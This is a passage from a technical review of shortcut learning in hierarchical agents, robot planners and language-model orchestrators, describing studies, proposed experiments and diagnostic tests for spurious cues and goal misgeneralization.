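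where $\ell$ is the label, left or right. An agent that follows the lamp has $R = 1$, and one that follows the label has $R = 0$. An agent that always goes left also has $R = 0$, so the experimenters must also switch the label with the lamp fixed and check that the choice changes.

With the blurred label, a perfect learner has $R = 1$ when the lamp's reliability is 98% or 100%, and $R = 0$ when it is 50% or 80%. The blurred input tests whether each agent finds the best rule for the input it receives. The faint input tests the case where a better rule is available but harder to learn.

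Two differences then address the main question. The first compares the agents on the full input, $R_{\text{hier, full}} - R_{\text{flat, full}}$, and measures the effect of hierarchy alone. The second measures whether an encoding that favours the lamp affects a manager more than a flat policy:

$$\big(R_{\text{hier, faint}} - R_{\text{hier, full}}\big) - \big(R_{\text{flat, faint}} - R_{\text{flat, full}}\big).$$

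Suppose both agents had a reliance of 0.10 with the full input, and the faint label raised it to 0.40 for the flat agent and 0.60 for the manager. Hierarchy alone would have no effect, while the encoding would add 0.30 to the flat agent's reliance and 0.50 to the manager's, a difference of 0.20.

| Result | Position it supports |
|---|---|
| The manager relies more on the lamp even with the full input and shared recordings | Hierarchy itself makes shortcuts more likely |
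| The faint label increases reliance equally in both agents | The encoding is at fault, whichever agent uses it |
| The faint label increases reliance more in the manager | Managers are especially vulnerable to a poor encoding |
| The agents differ only when each gathers its own experience | The difference comes from exploration or settled habits |
| The manager relies less on the lamp with the full input and shared recordings | Hierarchy protects against shortcuts |
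| The agents match within a narrow margin in every condition | The suspicion about managers is wrong, at least for tasks like this one |

Each condition would need many runs. If reliance varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, 30 runs per condition would be enough to detect an additional effect of 0.20, because its standard error would be about 0.07. With five runs per condition, the standard error would be about 0.18, and an effect of that size could easily be due to chance. Two agents, three inputs and four reliabilities make 24 conditions, or 720 runs for each stage, which is feasible in a small grid world like Liu and Jing's.

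A modest change to the green-ball experiment would help show what happens with camera images, which a grid world could not settle. The researchers could build the flat agent from Director's own code, with the same world model, action repeat and novelty bonus, but have a single policy choose every movement. They could then count the balls each agent reaches, both with the normal reward input and with that input held at a constant from the training range. A larger drop for the flat agent would support the claim that the hierarchy relies more on the image, while similar drops would suggest that the hierarchical agent was just better at reaching the ball.

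## Shortcuts in robot planners and language-model orchestrators

In many recent robots, the manager is a planner that writes the next subtask for a worker to turn into movements. The planner is usually a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input. In software, the manager is an orchestrator, a language model that assigns subtasks to other models or tools and combines their results. Both fit the two-level loop, but many learn differently from the managers in classical hierarchies. Robot planners often learn from examples rather than reward, and in those cases sparse reward can't explain their shortcuts.

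Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, built planners in two common ways. They fine-tuned one on recorded robot episodes that another model had labelled with suitable commands. For the other, they used an existing model that learned from past observations and commands in its prompt. The planners receive the task and a camera image. The worker receives the image and the planner's command but not the overall task, so Chen, Bhatia and colleagues expect it to learn fewer spurious associations between task and movement. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) describes a similar planner, fine-tuned to write subtasks and report when each is finished, but treats it as an interface and doesn't optimize it separately as a policy.

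A planner trained by imitation can still learn a shortcut. If the lamp in the warehouse matches the label in 95% of recorded decisions, a planner that follows the lamp will reproduce 95% of them. Each of the remaining recordings is more informative than a failed episode because it shows the right choice, but the planner gets no feedback from the deliveries that result from its own choices. An off-the-shelf planner was trained on data that wasn't collected for the robot's tasks, so the robot's designers may not know which cues to test.

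### A camera angle that selected the task

Two studies of flat policies show how spurious cues get into robot data. Both tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one such model, π0, on recordings from a real robot arm with two cameras. The recordings from the first camera all showed one task, and those from the second camera all showed another. When the researchers combined the first camera's view with the instruction for the second task, the robot carried out the first task.

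| Training recordings | Shortcut score | Success with new pairings of camera and task |
|---|---|---|
| Each task from its own camera | 0.6 | 20% |
| The same, plus a third task from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| The same two tasks, plus generated images from the other camera's viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

The shortcut score is a human judgement of how strongly the robot tended to do the task associated with the camera viewpoint. The third task is a remedy that adds no recordings of either original task from the other camera. Each camera now shows two tasks, so the policy must use the instruction to tell them apart.

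Xing and colleagues explain the shortcut with a measure of how much the relevant factors $u$, such as the instruction, and the irrelevant factors $v$, such as the viewpoint, reveal about each other:

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}.$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information and $H$ is the entropy, which measures how varied a factor is. For two equally large sets of recordings that share no tasks or viewpoints, the measure equals $4/(C+4)$, where $C$ is the sum of four entropies in bits, one for each factor in each set. More variety within the sets thus lowers the measure.

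However, the same value can describe different situations. If each set contains one task and four equally common viewpoints, $C$ is 4 and the measure is 0.5, but each viewpoint identifies the task, so a policy can succeed in training without using the instruction. If each set instead contains four tasks and one viewpoint, the measure is again 0.5, but the viewpoint only narrows eight tasks down to four, so the policy has to use the instruction to succeed.

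In LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, Xing and colleagues trained models on data that paired ranges of viewpoints with sets of object positions, then tested them on the opposite pairings. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together reduced reliance on the shortcut in all three models tested. More object positions also helped, except in a model that received no written instruction. But variety did harm when each task had its own viewpoint. Increasing the number of these task-specific viewpoints from 2 to 10 reduced one model's success with new pairings to zero.

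The same problem probably affects much larger datasets. Xing and colleagues examined Open X-Embodiment, which combines more than a million episodes from many laboratories. They found little variety within its component datasets and little overlap between them. Three policies trained on it were told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one component dataset. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different component. The researchers did not identify the exact cue in this case.

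These failures occurred in flat policies, which have no upper level. A planner fine-tuned on the same recordings would be exposed to the same correlation between viewpoint and task. It might still use the instruction, especially if it had learned to do so in earlier training, but the experiments don't test this.

### A name that recalls a place

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* separates two reasons a robot may return to a familiar place. The study tested six flat policies on LIBERO tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. The first test swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Five policies closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the object's new location in 42 of 200 episodes.

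This test can't show whether the scene or the instruction sent the arm to the old location, because both are associated with that location. The researchers therefore kept the scene the same and requested a different object in it. Three policies still went to the location for the scene's original task, practically ignoring the instruction. The other three, π0.5 and two related models, did use the instruction, but mostly by going to where the newly requested object had been in training.

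In π0.5, the instruction can affect movement by two routes. In one, the object's name picks out the matching part of the image, which then guides the arm. The other goes directly from the instruction to the movement. The researchers blocked each route in turn and used a stricter count of successes, which excluded reaches that a remembered location could explain. When objects had been moved, the unmodified policy reached the target in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The policy was therefore already using the object's new location, but the direct route often overrode it.

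Ordinary tests would not have revealed this conflict, because both routes led to the same place when every object was in its usual position. In that setting, π0.5 reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes even when the researchers blocked the direct route.

The study's remedy needs no further training. It strengthens the effect of the image route and subtracts the effect of the direct route while the policy generates each movement. On one group of tasks with moved objects, it raised the share of episodes in which the gripper reached the target from 22.0% to 52.6%, and task success from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%. The remedy did not help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, whose name the model could not reliably match to the object in the image.

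If a policy like this served as a worker, the arm might go to the soup's old location even if the planner correctly commanded the worker to pick up the soup. The fault would be in the worker, but the planner could perhaps prevent the error by giving the target's position in the image. The worker built by Chen, Bhatia and colleagues accepts such commands, which they recommend for objects that a policy doesn't recognize by name.

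### A worker that ignored its planner

A worker can also ignore the planner's choice altogether. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a two-level system built from π0.5. The planner receives the camera images, the instruction and the robot's current position, and outputs a series of waypoints, each with a target position, a gripper setting and a duration. The worker receives the next waypoint, but also has access to the planner's internal representation of the images and instruction.

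To measure whether the worker used the target position $q$, the researchers changed it by $\delta$ and left everything else alone. They compared the effect with that of redrawing $\epsilon$, the random noise from which the worker generates its movements:

$$S(\delta) = \frac{\operatorname{median}\,\lVert \pi_L(q+\delta;\epsilon) - \pi_L(q;\epsilon)\rVert}{\operatorname{median}\,\lVert \pi_L(q;\epsilon') - \pi_L(q;\epsilon)\rVert}.$$

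Replacing the target with the robot's starting position changed the movements only 0.6% as much as redrawing the noise did. Swapping the main camera image changed them 2.81 times as much as redrawing the noise, and swapping the instruction changed them 1.58 times as much. On LIBERO's long tasks, the system succeeded 91.0% of the time both with the targets intact and with them erased.

The worker didn't need the target because the images and instruction usually determined where to go. Relying on them isn't necessarily a shortcut, since they may include the determining feature. But it means the system's high score provides no evidence about how the planner chose targets, because the planner could have chosen every one by a spurious cue without affecting the score.

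Xie and colleagues first forced the worker to use the target by feeding the distance to it into every layer of the worker. This created a shortcut. In training, the distance is roughly the sum of the movements the worker has to produce, so the worker can fit its training data without using the images. To guard against this, they then added noise to the target in training, sometimes removed it, and restricted its extra influence to the early part of generating a movement.

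| How the worker received the target | Response to a changed target | Response to a changed image (first row = 100%) | Success | Success lost when the target is erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As an ordinary input | 0.6% | 100% | 91.0% | 0 points |
| In every layer, without safeguards | 348% | 27% | 15% | 14 points |
| In every layer, with safeguards | 42.6% | 82% | 96.2% | 7.4 points |

A strong response to the planner is therefore not enough, because the second worker followed its target too closely to correct its movements by sight. Its planner also generated plans by a different method, but that made little difference in the systems with ordinary inputs. Xie and colleagues trained each version only once, so random variation could account for part of the gain in success from 91.0% to 96.2%. On a real two-armed robot, the last version succeeded in 51 of 60 trials, compared with 46 for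 the version with ordinary inputs, a difference too small to rule out random variation.

Workers do use a planner's choice when they can't get the information elsewhere. *RoboMME* (2026) provides tasks that require memory, such as handling the same cube that an earlier video showed. According to *Gamma* (2026), π0.5 succeeded on 84.1% of these tasks when it received correct subgoals at every decision, while a version fine-tuned without subgoals succeeded on 17.9%. The correct subgoals came from a planner with privileged access to the simulator and often included the target's position in the image. If success falls well below 84.1% when a learned planner supplies the subgoals to the same worker, the planner is the likely cause.

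### Copying the last subtask

Recognizing when a subtask has ended is a difficult part of planning. *RMBench* (2026) tests a system that uses a separate classifier for this. On tasks that require several steps of memory, replacing the classifier's output with the true signal raised average success from 28.5% to 45.3%. Much of the failure was therefore in the upper level, though this doesn't show which features misled the classifier.

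A planner without such a classifier can often be right by repeating its last subtask. The planner in *PointPilot* (2026) receives one camera image, the instruction and a written record of its earlier subtask predictions. An example prompt in *RoboMME* also lists the earlier subgoals, and the correct answer is the same as the last entry. *ActMem* (2026) uses this regularity to save time. Its planner treats the previous subtask as a draft, checks all its words at once, and keeps it unchanged in most decisions. This check uses the robot's current observations, so the high acceptance rate shows how often subtasks persist and is not evidence that the planner blindly copies them.

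Suppose a task has five subtasks and each lasts for ten decisions. After the first decision, 49 remain, and the right answer repeats the previous one in 45 of them. A planner that always copies the previous answer would be right about 92% of the time when tested on a record of correct decisions. In use, it would never leave the first subtask. Only the four transitions distinguish copying from correct planning, so a useful test has to score them separately.

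The planner sometimes needs the record to choose the right subtask, so removing it isn't a safe remedy. If a robot has to pick up a cube twice and then press a button, the image may look the same after the first and second attempts. *RMBench* reports that without a memory of completed subtasks, its planner can't tell how many attempts the robot has made. The planner needs to count attempts from the record without treating the last entry as proof that the subtask is still under way. If the record contains the planner's own predictions, as in *PointPilot*, there is a further risk that one mistaken entry will influence every later choice.

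The car's own recent motion is a similar cue for a driving planner. *VLG-Drive* (2026) includes this motion in the written prompt of a vision-language model, along with images and a route command. The motion is useful because a car can't change its speed instantly, but on a quiet road it may predict the next few seconds so well that the planner gains little from using the images. In one training example from *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), the car's speed falls only from 3.69 to 3.55 between 0.2 and 1 second ahead. A planner that kept the speed at 3.69 would overestimate the distance travelled after one second by less than 5%.

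The shortcut would matter when something in the scene required a sudden change, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. An experimenter could test for it by keeping the images fixed and changing the reported motion within a range that called for the same manoeuvre, then keeping the motion fixed and adding the pedestrian. Knowing that both systems have access to recent motion isn't enough to tell how either would do on this test.

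### Orchestrators that stop delegating

Orchestrators trained with reinforcement learning are closer to the classical manager, because much of their reward depends on the final answer. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, divides an orchestrator's work into five decisions: when to create another agent, which agent to give a subtask, how the agents communicate, how to combine their results, and when to stop. None of the works Zhang collected up to May 2026 explicitly used reinforcement learning to train the decision to stop.

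Zhang considers Kimi, Moonshot's family of models, the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. Moonshot reported that Kimi K2.5 could coordinate up to 100 subagents. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can also run several agents, but the companies don't disclose in their public documents whether they train this coordination with reinforcement learning. If either tool delegated too little, an outsider therefore couldn't attribute the problem to sparse reward.

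An orchestrator may collapse by giving all the work to one agent, using one tool for nearly everything, or answering directly instead of delegating. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents ParaManager, an orchestrator whose training was designed to prevent this. ParaManager receives the full question, the history of its own reasoning and its workers' results, and the remaining budget. It can either make up to four agent or tool calls at once or finish the task. It was first trained to imitate 4,470 successful runs, chosen so that no single tool dominated, and then trained with reinforcement learning on 3,742 mathematics problems.

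The second-stage reward is the sum of four scores, each between 0 and 1, for a correct answer, the required format, diversity and efficiency. Half of the diversity score is for making enough calls in parallel and half is for using enough different tools. The table applies this formula to four hypothetical runs with perfect format.

| Run | Correct answer | Diversity | Efficiency | Total, including 1 for format |
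|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several tools in parallel, correct, within budget | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| One tool, one call at a time, correct, within budget | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Several tools in parallel, wrong, within budget | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Several tools in parallel, correct, at twice the budget | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The diversity reward discourages collapse, but it gives a wrong answer from several tools the same total reward as a correct answer from one. It also rewards variety even when the question doesn't require it. An orchestrator could therefore avoid collapse and still choose its tools based on a spurious cue.

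Collapse doesn't require a cue either. Suppose an orchestrator can choose worker A or worker B for each question. On the 80% of questions that are routine, A succeeds 90% of the time and B 50%. On the other 20%, A succeeds 40% of the time and B 90%. Across all questions, A succeeds 80% of the time and B 58%, so an orchestrator that can't yet tell the two kinds apart will learn to prefer A. Perfect routing would succeed 90% of the time, but the orchestrator may settle on A before it learns to recognize the exceptions.

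The training method can make this habit hard to break. ParaManager's method samples several runs for each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With eight runs per question, an orchestrator that chooses B in 5% of runs will try it at least once on about 34% of questions, and one that chooses B in 1% of runs will try it on about 8%. The remaining questions provide no evidence that B would have done better.

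An orchestrator that always chooses A ignores all features of the question, including any spurious cue. The cause may also be a worker that doesn't function, as with collapsed options in classical agents. Answering directly is also sometimes a sensible choice, because on some tasks it may lose little accuracy. In *COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a single agent that sampled several lines of reasoning scored 93.3% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, about one point below the orchestrated system. But on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, it scored 67.5%, almost 17 points below.

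### Separating topic from difficulty

To show that an orchestrator relies on a cue, an experimenter has to change the cue without changing the reason for delegating. Yang and colleagues did this for tool use by adding a misleading tag to otherwise unchanged mathematics problems.

A model router, which chooses a language model for each question, needs a similar test. Suppose most mathematics questions in a router's training needed a strong, expensive model, while most history questions didn't. The router could learn to judge by topic instead of difficulty. An experimenter could run the strong model and a weaker one several times on each question and call a question hard if the strong model did much better. The next table shows invented results for the share of questions that the router sent to the strong model in such a test.

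| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60% | 85% |
| History | 5% | 40% |

Changing the topic from history to mathematics at the same difficulty raises the share by 50 percentage points on average, while changing the difficulty from easy to hard within a topic raises it by only 30. This router therefore relies more on topic than on difficulty. Some of that reliance may be the best it can do, since it has to judge difficulty before either model has answered, and topic may be the most reliable sign of difficulty available in training.

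An experimenter can test whether an orchestrator's choices depend on wording by asking the same question formally and informally. For tools, the experimenter can rewrite a tool's description without changing its function, or list the tools in a different order. A good orchestrator should still choose the same tool. In a second test, the experimenter can change what the tool can do, for instance by limiting a search engine to older documents, and describe the change clearly. The orchestrator should then change its choice if the missing documents matter. In both tests, the experimenter has to record which tool or model the orchestrator chose, not only whether the final answer was right.

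### Two plans that differ in one field

Chen, Liu and colleagues compare plans instead of questions. Their orchestrator, COLLATOR, reads the task and writes a complete plan before any worker starts. For each worker, the plan specifies a duty, a capacity level (how powerful a model to use) and the earlier workers whose results it receives. The reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, with a bonus for using little text and a penalty for a complicated plan. Ordinary training gives every word in the plan the same credit, so a good result also reinforces the plan's unnecessary parts.

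COLLATOR therefore also makes a copy of the plan, $\tilde y$, that differs from the original, $y$, in exactly one field. The edit removes a link between two agents, replaces a specific duty with a generic one, or lowers an agent's capacity by one level. The system runs both plans on the same task $x$ and computes

$$\Delta R = R(x,y) - R(x,\tilde y).$$

If the difference is large enough, training adds the loss

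$$-w \log \sigma\big(\beta\,\operatorname{sign}(\Delta R)\,[s(y)-s(\tilde y)]\big).$$

Here $s$ is the average log-probability that the orchestrator assigns to the words in the edited field. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss reacts. The weight $w$ grows with the size of the reward difference, up to a limit. Training on this loss makes the better version of the field more likely relative to the worse one.

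For example, suppose a plan uses a large model to check an answer and earns a reward of 1.8. With a medium-sized model as the checker, the plan gets the same answer more cheaply and earns 2.0. The orchestrator then learns to prefer the medium-sized model for checking. The comparison doesn't directly reward or penalize the rest of the plan.

This extra training raised accuracy on MMLU, GSM8K and AQuA (a set of algebra questions) by 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8 percentage points, respectively. It also reduced the amount of text that the workers processed by 16%, 10% and 32%. These reductions are clearer than the accuracy gains, since 1.2 points on MMLU is only 19 of 1,531 questions. They also fit the design of the edits, which always simplify a plan or reduce the resources it uses, and so are better suited to revealing unnecessary parts than missing ones. For example, if an agent already has the lowest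 capacity, no edit tests whether a stronger model would have helped.

The credit also depends on the rest of the plan. If two agents check the same calculation, cutting either one off from the final agent may not change the answer, even though cutting off both would let errors through. Each link would then look unnecessary when tested alone. After the orchestrator had learned to leave out one checker, a new comparison could show that the other was needed.

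The main limitation for shortcuts is that both plans respond to the same task. Suppose every training task that contains the word "prove" needs a large model. Lowering the capacity will reduce the reward each time, so the comparison will reinforce the large model whether the orchestrator is responding to the word or to the difficulty. An easy task containing "prove" would distinguish the two, because the smaller model would get a higher reward. COLLATOR would attribute that difference directly to the choice of capacity, whereas ordinary training would spread it over the whole plan. Each such task is therefore more informative with COLLATOR, but the training set still has to contain some.

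## Finding the level at fault and reducing reliance on cues

When a hierarchical agent fails in a new situation, its score doesn't show which part caused the failure. The encoder may have dropped the determining feature, the manager may be relying on a cue, or the worker may be executing correct commands poorly. A fix for one fault can be useless against another, so testing before retraining is worthwhile. Four tests distinguish most cases: switching the cue, giving the worker correct commands, retraining the manager on the full observation, and checking what the encoder passes on.

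### Switching the cue

The easiest test, taken from the proposed warehouse experiment, is to switch the lamp without changing the parcel's label and see whether the manager's order changes.

Déletang and colleagues ran this kind of test on two flat agents in a maze with a reward pill at one of two ends. Agent A trained only in mazes where the type of floor, grass or sand, always matched the pill's side. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and side. Both agents found the pill about 99% of the time when floor and side matched as in agent A's training, so their ordinary behaviour looked the same. When the researchers chose the pill's side independently of the floor, agent A's estimated chance of reaching the pill fell to 53.6% with the pill on the left and 47.3% with it on the right, while agent B's stayed at 99.6%. Setting the floor instead determined agent A's choice about 99%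 of the time and had almost no effect on agent B's.

Moving the pill exposed the fault without anyone having to suspect the floor. Déletang and colleagues note that identifying the feature an agent uses instead can be much harder. In the warehouse, the experimenter should switch the label as well as the lamp, because an order that stays the same when the label changes suggests a fault even if nobody has noticed the lamp.

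An agent can fail after such a change even if it doesn't rely on the cue. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) point out in *ReCCoVER* that setting a feature to a new value may make the task much harder or impossible, for instance by moving the goal out of reach. Their method fixes one feature at a time in important states and runs the agent from there. It also runs policies that learned the same task from different subsets of the features. If the original agent fails and a policy trained without the lamp as an input succeeds, the task is still possible, and the original agent's reliance on the lamp probably caused the failure. A single network learns all these policies by training with a random subset of its inputs hidden in each episode.

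Gajcin and Dusparic favour changes that produce states the agent has rarely visited. Such states contain unusual combinations of features, but the agent is also more likely to fail in them just because they are unfamiliar. Pointing a lamp left or right, as in training, is therefore a fairer test than removing it or making it blue.

### Correct orders for the same worker

To test the worker, the experimenter replaces the manager's choices with correct ones and changes nothing else. Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, did this with HIQL on eight difficult maze tasks. HIQL succeeded less than 20% of the time on many of them. With correct subgoals and the same worker, success rose to around 90%, so most of the fault lay above the worker. (The correct subgoals were always in the next cell of the maze.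 If the manager normally set more distant ones, the replacement also made the worker's job easier.)

But Ahn and colleagues traced the manager's mistakes to the value function used to train it, so the manager was not following a spurious cue. Along an optimal path, the estimated value should rise steadily towards the goal. On paths of 250 to 2,000 steps, they found that the estimates were good near the goal, but farther away they often fell when they should have risen. Because of these errors, the manager's training gave too little weight to good moves and too much to bad ones. Updating the value over several steps at once reduced the errors and produced a better manager, which supports the diagnosis. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes noisy values as a central bottleneck for methods that choose subgoals this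 way.

Poor orders alone therefore don't show that a manager has learned a shortcut. Switching the cue helps distinguish a shortcut from noise, because poor orders caused by noise shouldn't change systematically with the lamp.

This test works only if the worker follows orders. Many workers follow even mistaken ones. According to *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), the worker in a standard two-level system pursues a mistaken subgoal and loses track of the final goal. But the robot worker that Xie and colleagues studied succeeded as often with its targets erased as with them intact. Correct orders would not have improved such a system, however bad its planner was. A system can also score low with correct orders because of how the orders are encoded, as happens when both docks share a code.

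### The full observation, and what the encoder keeps

If the worker is sound and the manager follows the lamp, the experimenter still has to check whether the encoding contains a better feature for the manager to use. The experimenter can train new managers on the full observation, with the same episodes and rewards. Other new managers should be trained on the old encoding, because a different random start can change which feature a network learns. If only those trained on the old encoding follow the lamp, the encoder is at fault.

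That result doesn't show whether the encoder lost the label or only made it hard to read. A probe, a small network trained to predict the label from the encoder's output while the encoder stays fixed, can help tell which happened.

The probe needs separate data in which the lamp and the label are unrelated, because in ordinary training episodes it could score 95% from the lamp alone, even if the encoder had erased the label. With a random lamp, the score would be 50% for an erased label, 90% for one with 10% hidden errors and 100% for an exact one. If the score is below the lamp's reliability in training, following the lamp was the best rule the manager could have learned. A high score shows that the information is present, but the manager may still not use it.

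The table shows all four tests applied to five invented warehouse systems. The test parcels are divided equally between the docks, and the lamp's state is random.

| Fault | Orders that change when the lamp switches | Orders that change when the label switches | Success with correct orders | Orders that change with the lamp after retraining on the full observation | Probe's accuracy on the label |
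|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder blurs the label | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Encoder makes the label hard to read | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Manager follows the lamp although the label is easy to read | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Worker follows the lamp instead of its orders | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| "Right dock" option fails, so the manager always picks "left" | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

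All five systems deliver exactly half the parcels correctly, so the overall score can't distinguish them. Real results would be less clear-cut, and faults can occur together. If the probe scored 90% and the manager still followed the lamp after retraining on the full observation, both the encoder and the manager's training would need attention.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

These tests are easier to design when the agent's inputs have names. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a shortcut in the video game Pong this way. Some of their flat agents received pixels, as usual, while others received a list of objects with their positions and relations such as the distance between two objects. They then converted each object-based policy into a decision tree, which a person can read step by step.

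In Pong, the player moves a paddle to return a ball past an opponent. The tree compared the height of the agent's paddle with that of the opponent's and largely left out the ball. This worked because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a slight delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, and Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable signal. If so, Pong is a real case in which a cue reaches the agent more reliably than the determining feature.

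| Agent | Average score in ordinary Pong | With the opponent's paddle hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 16.4 | About as bad as random play |
| Objects, including the opponent | 17.2 | About as bad as random play |
| Objects, without the opponent | 17.5 | Still able to play |
| Random play | −20.7 | |

Scores in ordinary Pong did not reveal the problem, since every trained agent beat the human reference score of 14.6. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect an agent's action, did not reveal it either. They marked both paddles and the ball, which looked sensible.

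Removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining fixed the problem. The new agents could play with the opponent visible or hidden, mostly by returning the ball in steep shots that were hard for the opponent to reach. Their success also shows that hiding the paddle had not made the game impossible. The evidence of a shortcut is a little weaker for the pixel agents, because a missing paddle is unfamiliar input and there was no decision tree to inspect. Delfosse and colleagues also built a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, which breaks the correlation with a less drastic change to the game.

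Giving agents extra reward for keeping their paddle level with the ball also helped them learn to play without relying on the opponent. In random play, this reward made useful feedback more frequent, about once every 820 steps instead of every 2,230.

The same method could be applied to a manager that chooses from a written description of the scene. However, Delfosse and colleagues took almost error-free object lists from the game's memory, and someone had to recognise that the opponent was not needed. Some features can't simply be removed. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a medical system that learns to send people with arm pain to urgent care, because arm pain often accompanies a heart attack. Arm pain should not affect the decision if the system's input already includes the heart attack, but it matters for a patient with an injured arm.

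### Training where the policy falls furthest short

Nobody has to identify the cue if training itself can seek out the levels where it fails. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* does this with regret, the gap between the best return possible in a level and the return that the current policy gets there:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is a level, such as a particular maze, and $V$ is the expected return. Standard training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training adds an adversary, an algorithm that chooses the mix $\Lambda$ to make the policy's regret as large as possible, and looks for the policy that does best against it:

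$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\big[G(\pi;\theta)\big].$$

If a manager follows a lamp that is wrong in 2% of episodes, its average regret is only 0.02, but an adversary that picks only those episodes raises it to 1. The manager then trains mostly on episodes where the lamp is wrong, until it learns to use the label.

Two theorems make the contrast precise for returns scaled between 0 and 1. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and suppose that training ends within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible result. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, standard training may produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal in every level, because failing completely in the distinguishing levels lowers the average return by at most $\alpha$. This can't happen under minimax regret, because a policy that observes the whole level could in principle have zero regret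 in every level. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that optimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each level.

A manager with a compressed view may be unable to avoid some regret, and the guarantee weakens by that amount. In the warehouse, suppose the manager sees the lamp exactly but sees a label that is wrong at random 10% of the time. Following the label keeps its worst-case regret down to 0.10, compared with 1 for following the lamp. Minimax regret therefore favours the label, although standard training favours the lamp. Following the label is five percentage points less accurate while the lamp remains 95% reliable. If the encoder has lost the label, the manager can do no better than guess, with a regret of 0.50.

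The experiments used flat agents in three small grid worlds and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%.

| Environment | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share at which standard training generalised correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
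| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

The regret-based methods usually worked at smaller shares. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them generalised correctly at 1%. One method stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them again, and a more flexible one also makes small edits to the stored levels. The flexible method worked in all three environments at every share above zero when it could calculate the best possible return exactly.

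The other versions still had trouble when distinguishing levels were very rare. An adversary that only replays levels can't use a distinguishing level it has never drawn, and the edits in the main experiments didn't create new ones. With edits that could create them, the flexible method sometimes succeeded even when the original mix contained none.

In Keys and Chests, the flexible method did worse than standard training when it relied on an estimate of the best possible return. Designers usually don't know this return, so the practical version uses the highest return an agent has ever achieved in the level. If a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one, the method estimates a regret of zero and drops the level as already mastered, although two chests remain.

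The method also assumes that designers can train in distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct there. In a hierarchy, which these experiments didn't cover, the worker might be unable to reach the right dock. Every parcel for that dock would then produce high regret, whatever the manager orders. The adversary would concentrate on those parcels and might neglect the ones where the manager follows the lamp. Designers could avoid this by testing the worker first, or by measuring regret against the best manager that could use the same worker.

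### Finding which subgoals cause which results

Unlike a flat policy, a hierarchy has a set of subgoals from which the manager chooses, and researchers can also intervene there. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *D3HRL*, try to keep spurious correlations out of that set. Their main test is a simplified version of Minecraft in which an agent has to gather wood and stone, make tools and finally smelt iron. The agent gets a reward only at the end, and some actions take several steps to have an effect.

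D3HRL first looks for possible causes by training networks, for each delay up to a chosen maximum, to predict each quantity from earlier actions and quantities. It keeps the links that improve the predictions, but many of these are misleading. In one example, the agent's action affects both wood and stone three steps later, and the amount of wood carries over from step to step. The amount of wood four steps ago can then help predict the amount of stone now, although wood doesn't produce stone.

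To remove such links, D3HRL applies a conditional-independence test. It asks how much the earlier amount of wood adds to a prediction of stone once the other known causes of both are part of the prediction:

$$I\big(\text{wood}_{t-4}\,;\,\text{stone}_t \;\big|\; \text{other known causes of stone, known causes of wood}\big).$$

This conditional mutual information is zero if wood adds no information. D3HRL keeps a link only if the estimate is above 0.05, a threshold that Zhao and colleagues chose in a separate experiment on their own tasks. If a link passes the threshold at several delays, D3HRL treats the shortest delay as the real one. The agent then trains a controller for each new subgoal. The controller can select the subgoals that cause its own subgoal, or take primitive actions. For example, the controller for a stone pickaxe can select the subgoals for stone and sticks.

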